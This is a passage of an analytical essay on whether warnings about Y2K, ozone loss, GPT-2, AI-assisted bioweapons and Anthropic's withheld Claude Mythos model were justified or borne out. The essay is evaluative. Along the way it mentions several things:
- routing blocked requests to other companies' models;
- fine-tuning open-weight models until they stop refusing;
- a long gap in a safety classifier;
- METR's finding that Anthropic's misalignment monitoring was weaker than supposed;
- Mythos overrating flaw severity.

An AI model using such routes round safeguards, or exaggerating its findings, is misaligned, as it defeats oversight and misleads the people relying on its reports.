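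Some Y2K repairs would have happened without the public alarm. The New York Stock Exchange had finished its project by the end of 1996, after seven years of work, so it must have started around 1989, well before the alarm. Faults also became apparent throughout the 1990s, as companies began to handle dates beyond 1999. One insurer sent out renewals for cover running from 1996 to 1900.

Anderson describes a warning that had no effect. In 1986 his boss, the security manager at a British bank, pointed out that the bank's new accounting software would start to fail in 1999. The directors had already approved the software and refused to reconsider. The manager resigned the following February, and the bank eventually spent a fortune fixing the problem. He was right about the danger, but the bank acted because the deadline was approaching, not because of his warning.

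Nobody did much to settle these questions about Y2K afterwards. According to Quiggin, Australia's Senate produced a five-page report that endorsed spending $12 billion, and a 30-page American report called the repair effort a success but found that small businesses had been right to wait and fix systems only when they failed. Phillimore and Davison (2002), in *A precautionary tale*, noted that there was little discussion of whether the spending had been justified. The usual answer was that it was worth it "just to be on the safe side", and that organizations had gained better computer systems.

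The lack of a good evaluation is a pity, because one would have been cheap. Researchers could have kept copies of a few hundred unrepaired systems, run them past midnight on isolated machines and estimated the cost of each failure. At $30 million, such a study would have cost a ten-thousandth of the lower estimate of the spending. Without it, the most reasonable view is that the warning was right about some large and medical systems and greatly overstated for most small organizations. Thomas, who had led Deloitte's international consulting on the problem, grants that consultants and suppliers exaggerated the threat to some extent.

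### The ozone layer

The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit production of CFCs, and they later agreed to phase them out.

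In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated the atmosphere's chemistry, temperature and winds with production of ozone-destroying chemicals growing by 3% a year without regulation. The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone held steady until about 2053 and then fell almost to zero within five years. By 2060, summer levels of skin-burning ultraviolet radiation had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

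The evidence for avoided ozone loss is far better than the evidence for avoided Y2K failures. Chemists can measure how chlorine destroys ozone in a laboratory, and scientists can check their models against the ozone hole that opens over Antarctica every spring. The same reactions happen everywhere, whereas each unrepaired computer system would have failed in its own way.

The simulation still depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved. Production might have grown more slowly than 3%, which would have delayed the damage. More importantly, governments are very unlikely to have let two-thirds of the ozone layer disappear without acting, so crediting the treaty with preventing the full 67% loss is too generous. Something like fixing on failure would have happened eventually, but it would have been a slow and unreliable backup, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades and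 the harm would have lasted long after governments acted.

It is harder to say how much credit the 1974 warning deserves. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had observed the damage, and the warning is the natural explanation. The treaty came two years after British scientists reported the Antarctic hole in 1985, and that discovery might have led to an agreement even without the warning. Even in that case, the earlier research had prepared scientists to work out what was causing the hole.

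### Safeguards against biological misuse

No one has a model of AI-assisted terrorism comparable to the models of the atmosphere. The closest thing is only expert opinion about a hypothetical case. In the Forecasting Research Institute's influenza scenario, specialists thought that strong safeguards would cut the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4%.

There is more direct evidence that safeguards have stopped something. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 reply in which Amodei says that Anthropic has blocked "potential attempts to misuse our models for bioweapons". Like the fielder's catch, a blocked request is an identifiable event, but it doesn't show what would have happened next. For example, when a software developer rerouted blocked requests to other companies' models, the safeguard had closed only one route.

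Outsiders also can't assume that a safeguard was working just because a company had announced it. According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier that automatically filters dangerous requests. It retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, but still called that risk low. Anyone who had credited the classifier with the absence of attacks during those months would have been at least partly wrong. The absence of attacks doesn't show that the classifier was unnecessary, either, because even if the annual risk without it was 1.25%, there was about a 99% chance that eleven months would pass without an attack.

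Amodei's reply also fits the view that Anthropic did not need public warnings to adopt its safeguards. He says the company has strong biological safeguards "because we've seen concerning results in bio uplift trials" and because it has seen possible attempts at misuse, and he doesn't mention public warnings. Anthropic's own research seems to have led to both the testimony and the filters. If so, crediting the testimony for the filters would be the mistake Collins warns against, confusing two effects of a common cause with a cause and its effect.

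Amodei argues in the same reply that Anthropic sets an example that raises standards across the industry, which he calls a "race to the top". OpenAI activated its strongest biological protections in July 2025, two months after Anthropic did, which fits his account. But companies whose models reach similar abilities at about the same time will tend to add protections at about the same time, so the dates alone can't show whether Anthropic's example influenced OpenAI.

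### Open-weight models as a comparison group

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Anthropic, by contrast, restricted the release of Claude Mythos. Once someone has downloaded a model, the developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it, and a user with modest skill can train it further until it stops refusing requests. Open-weight models therefore serve as a rough control group. If they can help with biological weapons as much as models behind company filters can, and no attack follows, the filters probably weren't what prevented one.

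In August 2025 OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study of its own open-weight model, gpt-oss. The researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible at biological tasks related to creating threats. Even then, it did worse than o3, the company's closed model, and at best slightly better than existing open-weight models. The study is more than a year old and does not cover the open-weight models of 2026. It suggests that in the summer of 2025 there was no good comparison group, because the best unguarded models were weaker than the guarded ones. They were also weaker than the models that had failed to make Active Site's novices competent.

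The comparison has probably only just begun, if it has begun at all. If open-weight models lag six months behind Claude Mythos Preview, which had likely crossed Anthropic's lower threshold by April 2026, the first comparable one would have appeared in October 2026. That leaves about two months of consequences to observe so far, which is too short a time to draw conclusions in either direction. If they lag a year, the first comparable model will appear in April 2027.

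The Tech Against Terrorism study suggests that people can already find unguarded help, but it tested what models would say, not whether their advice would work in a laboratory.

Even a long record would be hard to interpret. Screening of DNA orders and the difficulty of laboratory work apply to users of every model, so a lack of attacks with open-weight models could mean that those obstacles were enough to prevent them. It could also be luck, since it would take about 270 years without an attack to cut the odds that the annual risk is 1.25% rather than 0.4% by a factor of ten.

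A much quicker approach would be to repeat Active Site's trial with three groups of novices, one using a current open-weight model with its refusals removed, one using a guarded commercial model and one using only the internet. If the first group did much better than the other two, the commercial safeguards would be preventing something, though people could already get round them by using open-weight models. If all three did equally badly, the difficulty of the work would be the main reason no harm occurred. The trial would need far more than the original 153 participants, because so few of them succeeded.

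### Misalignment and limited ability

Other warnings concern misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims that their developers did not intend. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low because the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, severe misalignment it had failed to notice was very unlikely, and its monitoring and other controls would probably limit most of the remaining harm. It called the controls only "somewhat likely" to succeed if a model was misaligned everywhere and nobody knew.

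In October, three METR researchers examined that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

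If METR is right, the models could not have caused a catastrophe even with poor safeguards, so nobody can yet say that warnings of misalignment prevented one by producing safeguards. This doesn't make the warnings false, since most of them were about more capable systems.

The review deserves moderate weight. The researchers describe it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, although it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. The researchers also relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so they may have missed problems that the company missed. That is a reason to doubt the verdict that the risk was low, but it doesn't support the idea that the safeguards were responsible.

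Limited ability is also a backup that developers are working hard to remove. Anthropic raised its own rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between its two risk reports of 2026. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the related danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research. With much more access to the company's data than before, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

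## GPT-2 and Claude Mythos: models withheld as too dangerous

Most people who warn about AI have to persuade someone else to take precautions. OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in 2026 were each warning about a model that they owned and could withhold themselves. The link from warning to precaution is therefore direct in both cases, whereas it is hard to establish for Amodei's testimony. It is harder to tell whether the models were dangerous and whether withholding them prevented any harm.

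Some of the same people took part both times. Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 announcement and later helped found Anthropic.

### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It could write a page of coherent prose, but even on familiar topics only about half of its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) warned that people could use such a system to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive or fake social media posts. Because of these concerns, the company released only a version about 8% of the size.

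The announcement was fairly modest. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and expected that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway. It gave no probability, date or amount of harm. It described what people could do with "systems like GPT-2", so the warning could be about this one model or about language models in general.

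Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported the next day that academic specialists in language processing had reacted mostly negatively and accused OpenAI of wanting media hype. One AI publication wrote an open letter urging the company to release the model.

In May OpenAI switched to a "staged release", publishing larger and larger versions while sharing the biggest ones with selected partners. One partner, a group at Cornell University, asked people to rate how credible each version's output was.

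| Public release | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | about 350 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

By August the public could use a model whose writing people found almost as convincing as the full model's. Withholding the full model for another three months therefore protected people very little, and OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to release it. Other developers had also published larger models by then.

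OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no actual cases. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI had also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone.

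So the capability had arrived, at least in a crude form, without the harm. But OpenAI made its statement on the day it released the full model, so the lack of misuse until then was evidence only about the smaller versions. The company also acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

### Later verdicts on GPT-2

In March 2025, OpenAI came close to agreeing with its critics in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which presented the GPT-2 decision as an example of treating a system with more caution than its apparent power called for. The company explained that it had expected human-level AI to arrive in one sudden jump, which made it sensible to practice on weak systems. Its newer view is that progress is gradual and that developers learn most by releasing models and watching how people use them.

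Others have also concluded that the danger from GPT-2 never appeared. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* attributes this partly to the alternatives available by November 2019. Mowshowitz wrote in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that GPT-2's impact turned out to be "nothing", but that this was clear only in hindsight.

This verdict is more secure than any similar verdict about biological weapons because OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. Anyone could download it after that, so OpenAI's restrictions can't explain why nobody seems to have used it for large-scale deception since. The nine-month delay may have given people some time to prepare, but it mainly produced a detector that OpenAI itself thought inadequate.

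The opposite view is that machine-written spam and propaganda have since proved the warning right. The evidence supports this for spam. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that volunteers who maintain free software were facing "a deluge of low-quality, AI-generated bug reports", and the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman said his colleagues had called such reports "AI slop". The evidence for propaganda is weaker. OpenAI's 2025 document still listed personalized propaganda and phishing among the misuses it worried about, but a month later Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

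This defense works only if the warning was about language models in general. OpenAI did say in November 2019 that misuse would become more likely as the text became more reliable, which is roughly what happened with spam. But later models wrote that spam, and withholding GPT-2 did not prevent it.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had helped plan GPT-2's release, rejected the company's new account of its history. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his reply that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden jump. He said the staged release was an early case of the gradual deployment that OpenAI now recommends, with lessons shared at each step, and that many security experts had thanked the company for it. In effect, he argued that people should judge the decision on what was known in 2019.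 He also feared that the new account would establish a rule that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before slowing down.

Brundage was defending his own work, but his account of the staged release is correct and matches OpenAI's announcements at the time. Even by his own standard, though, not everything favors him, because OpenAI already knew in February 2019 that others could copy the model, which limited what withholding it could achieve. That year the engineer Chip Huyen doubted that the staged release had been useful in itself, because the work was so easy to replicate, but thought it might set a useful precedent. There is some sign that it did. OpenAI's timeline for 2019 records that the company Hugging Face decided not to release the large GPT-2 model, and that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI kept back the large versions of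 a similar model called GROVER. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI, in its own six-month review, judged both the staged release and the research partnerships worth repeating.

The warning about GPT-2 would count as wrong if the full model had been freely available for, say, two years and nobody had documented large-scale use of it for any of the purposes OpenAI listed. That seems to be what happened, so this narrow warning probably fails, though a defender could argue that better models replaced GPT-2 before spammers used it. The broader warning would fail if convincing machine-written text had become cheap to produce and people had not used it for spam, phishing or fake news in any quantity. The flood of bug reports already makes that hard to claim.

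### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company wrote that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws. It expected the ability to spread before long, perhaps to people who would not use it safely, and said the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

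Under Project Glasswing, eleven outside organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, got access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic extended access to more than 40 others and promised up to $100 million in free use. It did not intend to release the model generally, but it wanted to sell equally capable models once it had safeguards that could block dangerous uses.

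Anthropic offered far more evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. It described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. Another flaw had survived for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The developers had already fixed both. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, so that outsiders can later confirm it knew the details in April.

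Its first progress report, in May, included a check of Mythos Preview's severity ratings. The model had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical. Anthropic and independent security firms examined 1,752 of them and found that 91% were real but only 62% deserved the rating. The model exaggerated severity fairly often, but if the 62% rate held for all 6,202, it would have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in widely used software.

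Reactions in April ranged widely. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, independent developer Willison (2026) accepted the company's reasons. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, saw ordinary progress. He pointed out that the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found more than 500 serious flaws, and he regarded the increase from its 66.6% to Mythos's 83.1% on CyberGym, a standard test, as solid but incremental. Marcus passed on similar suspicions of hype in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*

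Newport also relied on an experiment by the security company AISLE, in which small, cheap models spotted a flaw that Anthropic had showcased. A reader replied to his post by quoting AISLE's caveat that it had given the models the faulty piece of code, often with hints. A real search begins with an entire program, so the experiment provides little evidence of whether the small models could have found the flaw unaided.

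### Epoch AI's review

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed all the public evidence the research group could find. It separated two abilities that an attacker needs but that the argument had tended to merge. Discovery means finding a weakness in software. Exploitation means working out how to use a known weakness to do something harmful, such as running the attacker's own code on the machine.

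For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval from three to 13 months. The review also found that CyberGym was nearly at its ceiling, so the gap that Newport read as incremental probably understated the difference. The gap was much larger in Anthropic's own test on Firefox, where Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview produced 181. Newport cites a researcher who noted that the Firefox attack required some common security features to be off, which is a fair reason to discount that figure somewhat.

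The evidence on discovery was less clear. In May, 21 large organizations recorded serious flaws at 3.6 times the 2025 level. But they had just received a lot of free computing to search for flaws, and earlier models might have found as many with the same computing. In curl, a small program that other AI tools had already checked thoroughly, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought the model's main practical advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms overall and better judged which flaws mattered.

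Anthropic had claimed a leap in both abilities. On this evidence it was right about exploitation, and its claim about discovery remains unproven.

### The May reports that the alarm was overstated

The claim that experts had dismissed the danger comes largely from one article, Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (20 May 2026). It reported that fears were "looking overstated" a month after the release, and quoted four people by name and one anonymously.

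Isaac Evans, who runs the security firm Semgrep, held the view closest to the headline. He called the model "a real technical advance" but said that what was known about its real-world use did not support the scale of the response. The anonymous researcher, who had used Mythos early on, said that for months or years AI had been finding more flaws than people could fix, but acknowledged that Mythos could work from less detailed instructions than earlier models, which lowered the barrier for beginners. Anthony Grieco of Cisco, a Glasswing partner, said that organizations needed computing power and a well-built setup to get the most out of it. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, said that criminals were already very good without AI. Nick Adam of the financial company State Street thought that the remaining technical barriers would fall "pretty quickly".

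None of the people Reuters quoted denied that the model could do what Anthropic described. Their doubts were about how quickly and how much attackers would benefit. The article also reported that, nine days earlier, Google had announced the first known case of a major criminal group using AI to discover a new software flaw and planning to exploit it on a large scale.

Some readers took away a stronger message. aninformedcitizen's online essay *The Drill* said that "the scare was officially over" by the middle of May and that Reuters had declared the alarm overstated. The essay accepted this reassurance but warned readers not to "mistake the absence of a disaster for the presence of a defence". That warning is sound. The reassurance was also weak because only vetted organizations had the model in May, so a quiet month could not show what criminals would do with it. Wiblin made an alarming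 video about the model in April but later, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put the chance that people had overstated its abilities at 50%.

### The comparison with GPT-5.5

The best objection to withholding Mythos was that the public already had access to a model about as good. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored close to Mythos on several tests, and no cyber catastrophe had followed its general release. If the two models were equally capable, withholding Mythos probably prevented very little.

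The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models on two simulated attacks. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" involves industrial equipment. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and the figures below combine results from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and the later *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

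| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 attempts | never solved |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | never solved |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

People who said the models were about equal were right about the early version of Mythos. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic gave its partners the later version, which did better on both simulations. But with only ten attempts, a gap of three or more successes on the first simulation would appear by chance about 37% of the time even if GPT-5.5 and the later Mythos were equally good at it. Epoch AI's index is better evidence because it uses many more tests. It puts GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview about seven.

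Those figures suggest that Anthropic was withholding about four months of ordinary progress in exploitation. That is a modest amount, but it may help defenders a lot as they rush to repair old software. The institute's simulations have no active defenders, and the attacker starts with access to the network. They measure what a model can do when a tester directs it to attack, and a criminal may be able to do less with the version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI sells.

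### The general release in June

Anthropic withheld this level of ability from the public for about nine weeks. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, along with the restricted Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

The timing is awkward for Anthropic, because one week earlier its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had said that releasing such models would require highly robust safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. Perhaps the work was nearly finished and the earlier post was cautious, or Anthropic may have accepted a cruder solution than it wanted. The June post said that safeguards had to be both strong and precise, because defenders and attackers ask for similar things.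 Diverting doubtful requests to a weaker model can be a strong safeguard without being a precise one, and it makes the product worse for honest security workers.

GPT-2's full release removed every restriction, so the months that followed were a fair test of the danger. Fable 5's release replaced withholding with filters. If no wave of attacks follows, the filters may be working, or the danger may have been smaller than Anthropic thought. The US government later issued an export-control directive that suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so quiet months during the suspension shouldn't count as evidence about Fable's safeguards.

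### Harm from the precautions

The response to Mythos has also burdened the maintainers of open-source software, many of whom are volunteers. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to them, and they had fixed 75. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, said he was spending hours a day on vulnerability reports written with AI.

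The US National Security Agency had an outage in November 2026, which the director of national intelligence attributed to the agency's work on patching flaws that AI had found. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reported it as part of a cluster of failures that also hit Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, but only the NSA's was officially attributed to patching. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

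That outage should not count as the harm Anthropic predicted, because the warning was about attackers and a botched repair does not make an attack more likely. Ignoring the outage would be equally wrong, because it resulted from acting on a danger that AI had revealed. How much of it to attribute to Anthropic's announcement depends on whether the agency would have patched as quickly without the announcement, which nobody outside the agency seems to know.

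Some of these costs are justified. Suppose, with invented figures, that an outage costs an organization $5 million and a break-in costs $50 million. Installing a patch in a hurry, without two weeks of testing, raises the chance of an outage from 0.2% to 1%, which adds an expected cost of $40,000. Hurrying is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a break-in by more than 0.08 percentage points. It probably clears that threshold easily for a bank whose attackers may soon have a model like Mythos. For a small firm that few people would bother to attack, hurrying could do more harm than good, and an exaggerated warning would push the firm into the wrong choice.

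Restricting Claude Mythos also had a downside, because honest users had to wait for a better model. The same was true of GPT-2, but those users lost less because GPT-2 was less capable and made errors such as describing fires under water.

### What would make the Mythos warning wrong

Anthropic made several claims, and any of them could be wrong even if the others are right. The claim about the model's abilities would have failed if Epoch AI had found the model on the existing trend, but Epoch AI did not find this for exploitation. The claim about finding flaws could still fail if researchers gave Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget and the same unexamined software, and the newer model did not find more real flaws.

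On 2 June the company also forecast that many other AI companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months. "Many" is vague, but a scorer could define it now as five companies and use Epoch AI's index to compare the models. If only one or two companies have matched the April version of Mythos Preview by June 2027, the forecast will have been wrong.

The warning of severe consequences is conditional, since Anthropic described what might happen "without the necessary safeguards". It would count as wrong if models this capable became widely available with weak or no safeguards, much important software remained unpatched, and serious attacks still did not increase over the following year or two. Cyberattacks are common enough to make this test practical. If serious attacks normally number about 200 a year, chance alone would seldom move the total by more than about 30, so a doubling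 would stand out within a year. Attacks that come in waves would make the count noisier. Patching by Glasswing's partners would also hold the total down, so researchers should compare the partners' software with similar software that nobody scanned.

Some security specialists think the increase will never come. CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) reports their view that familiar security measures can largely control the threat. Anthropic recommends many of the same measures, such as quicker patching, multi-factor authentication and thorough logging. The disagreement is mostly about whether enough organizations will adopt them in time. If attacks stay flat, Anthropic's warning will have been wrong if most organizations did not adopt the measures, but the result will be consistent with both views if most did.

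## Whether a warning can be justified without being borne out

If serious cyberattacks never increase, the harm Anthropic warned of in April 2026 will not have happened, but the company may still have been right to warn. A warning is borne out if the event it predicted happens. It is justified if it was reasonable on the evidence available when it was made, whatever happened later. Brundage defended the caution over GPT-2 as justified in this sense, while people who said that the danger never appeared were arguing that the warning was not borne out.

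A doctor is right to send a patient with chest pain for an urgent scan even if the scan turns out to be clear. But if a man tells everyone to stay off a bridge because he dreamed it would fall, his warning is not justified, even if the bridge falls the next day.

People use "false alarm" for both justified and unjustified warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked 804 Americans what the term means. About 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then failed to happen, and 35% described a warning that someone gave without good cause, in a few cases by lying. So a person who calls the AI warnings of 2023 false alarms may mean only that no catastrophe followed, or may mean that someone gave them without good cause.

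### When a precaution is worth its cost

Most warnings urge people to do something, and how strong the evidence has to be depends on what that is. Suppose a disaster would cost L and has probability p if nobody acts. A precaution costs C and removes a share r of the risk. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L. With it, people pay C and still face an expected loss of p × (1 − r) × L. Acting is cheaper on average when

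p × r × L > C, or equally when p > C / (r × L).

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) uses the simplest form of the cost–loss rule, in which the precaution always works and people should take it whenever the probability of the harm exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent.

If a catastrophe would cause a loss of $1,000 billion, and a precaution costs $5 billion and removes 80% of the risk, the precaution is worth its cost when the probability of the catastrophe is above 5 / (0.8 × 1,000), or 0.625%.

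| Chance of disaster if nobody acts | Expected loss avoided | Gain after paying $5 billion | Chance that no disaster would have come anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $2.4 billion | −$2.6 billion | 99.7% |
| 0.625% | $5 billion | 0 | 99.4% |
| 2% | $16 billion | $11 billion | 98% |

Someone whose evidence supports a 2% chance of disaster should give the warning, even though the disaster probably won't happen. Heeding 50 such warnings would cost about $450 billion on average, including $250 billion for precautions and the losses from disasters they failed to prevent. Ignoring all 50 would cost about $1,000 billion, so heeding them is better even though about 49 of the precautions would turn out to have been unnecessary.

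In the Forecasting Research Institute's influenza scenario, strong safeguards cut the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people by 0.85 percentage points, which prevents at least 850 expected deaths a year. At $10 million a death, a round figure close to what US regulators use, the safeguards would be worth at least $8.5 billion a year.

The rule treats a loss of $1,000 billion as 200 times as bad as a loss of $5 billion, so anyone who especially wants to avoid ruin should act at a lower probability than the rule requires. The rule also compares acting only with doing nothing, so a precaution that passes may still be worse than an alternative. Spending half as much might remove nearly as much of the risk, or waiting a year might cost little and show whether the danger was real, as Quiggin argued about most Y2K repairs.

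### Jonas's argument

Hans Jonas set out his defense of alarmists in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. He was thinking mainly of environmental damage and biotechnology. Drawing on the account in Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, his premises are roughly these:

1. Modern technology lets people change the world for distant generations, and their ability to foresee the results falls short of their power to cause them.
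2. Some of the results could end humanity or ruin what is essential to it, and nobody may make that "a stake in the hazards of action".
3. With so much at stake and such poor forecasts, people should give a prediction of disaster priority over a prediction of benefits.
4. People feel little fear for descendants they will never meet, so they have to cultivate it by imagining the danger vividly. Jonas called this a "heuristics of fear".
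5. The purpose of predicting disaster is to get people to prevent it.

Hans Jonas concluded that it would be "the height of injustice" to deride the alarmists later because "it did not turn out so bad after all", as quoted in the Claremont Review of Books.

Jonas's conclusion rests mostly on the purpose of a warning. If someone warns of a disaster in order to prevent it, mocking them because it didn't happen punishes them for succeeding. This is persuasive when the warning helped, but Jonas's sentence applies equally to a baseless alarm. The argument supports the narrower conclusion that the absence of disaster does not by itself justify ridicule.

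Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity also replaces the cost–loss rule with a prohibition that applies whatever the probability or cost. It does not cover an epidemic that kills 100,000 people or a wave of cyberattacks, since neither threatens humanity as a whole. It also gives no guidance when every choice carries some risk of the worst outcome, as when delaying a dangerous technology might also delay a defense against some other catastrophe.

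He set a low standard of evidence because he thought merely possible disasters were enough to show people what they value, since they notice what they cherish when they imagine losing it. He described such scenarios as illustrations, not proofs. This seems a sound way to discover values, but anyone deciding whether to spend $5 billion needs some idea of how probable the disaster is.

### Excuses, costs and exaggeration

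Critics can fairly complain that Jonas excuses every alarm. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, arguing that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had good reasons to think it would not. Jonas's sentence would rule out deriding this man as much as anyone else who raised an alarm.

The cost–loss rule is stricter, but less so than it looks, because a large enough loss pushes the threshold almost to zero. If the loss is 8 billion lives at $10 million each, the same $5 billion precaution is worth buying whenever the risk exceeds about 1 in 16 million. Nobody can judge whether a risk is 1 in 16 million or 1 in 16 billion. The calculation is therefore little help with warnings of extinction, and people have to argue about whether there is good evidence that the disaster could happen at all. The collider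 lawsuit fails that test because experts had examined the proposed mechanism and rejected it. Warnings about AI are harder to dismiss, since many of the people giving them are experts in the field.

Critics also complain that Jonas ignores the downsides of precautions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists related charges against the "better safe than sorry" family of rules, including that they paralyze people and promote irrational fear. Even modest precautions can take a lot of time in total. According to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion a year.

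Y2K shows how hard the rule can be to satisfy when precautions are expensive. Suppose the world spent $300 billion and removed 80% of the risk, and that the 5% chance of serious disruption Anderson gave for Britain in 1998 applied worldwide. The spending would have been worthwhile only if the disruption would have cost more than $7.5 trillion, nearly a quarter of the world's output that year. Counting lesser failures, which Anderson thought more likely, would lower that figure. Even so, someone who was right to warn about Y2K could have been wrong to support all of the spending.

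The complaint about exaggeration is most serious for warnings by company heads. If nobody may criticize speakers when the disaster they warned of doesn't happen, they can exaggerate without penalty. Suppose the evidence supports a 1% chance of the $1,000 billion disaster and the speaker says 10%. Listeners should pay up to $8 billion for the precaution that removes 80% of the risk, but the exaggeration makes them willing to pay up to $80 billion. If the precaution costs $5 billion, buying it is still sensible, but the speaker has misled everyone. Whether the action was worthwhile and whether the speaker described the danger honestly are separate questions.

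Jonas wondered whether halting an ecological crisis might require a benign tyranny and what Plato called a noble lie, and critics accused him of authoritarianism. Dinneen replies that Jonas wrote these passages to frighten readers into changing voluntarily, before compulsion became the only option. If Dinneen is right, readers have to guess which of Jonas's alarming statements he meant literally, as they would with anyone who uses fear this way.

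### Tornado warnings and the boy who cried wolf

Exaggeration would backfire if false alarms made people stop listening. The best evidence on this comes from tornado warnings, because about three-quarters of those issued in the US are false alarms and forecasters keep records of them.

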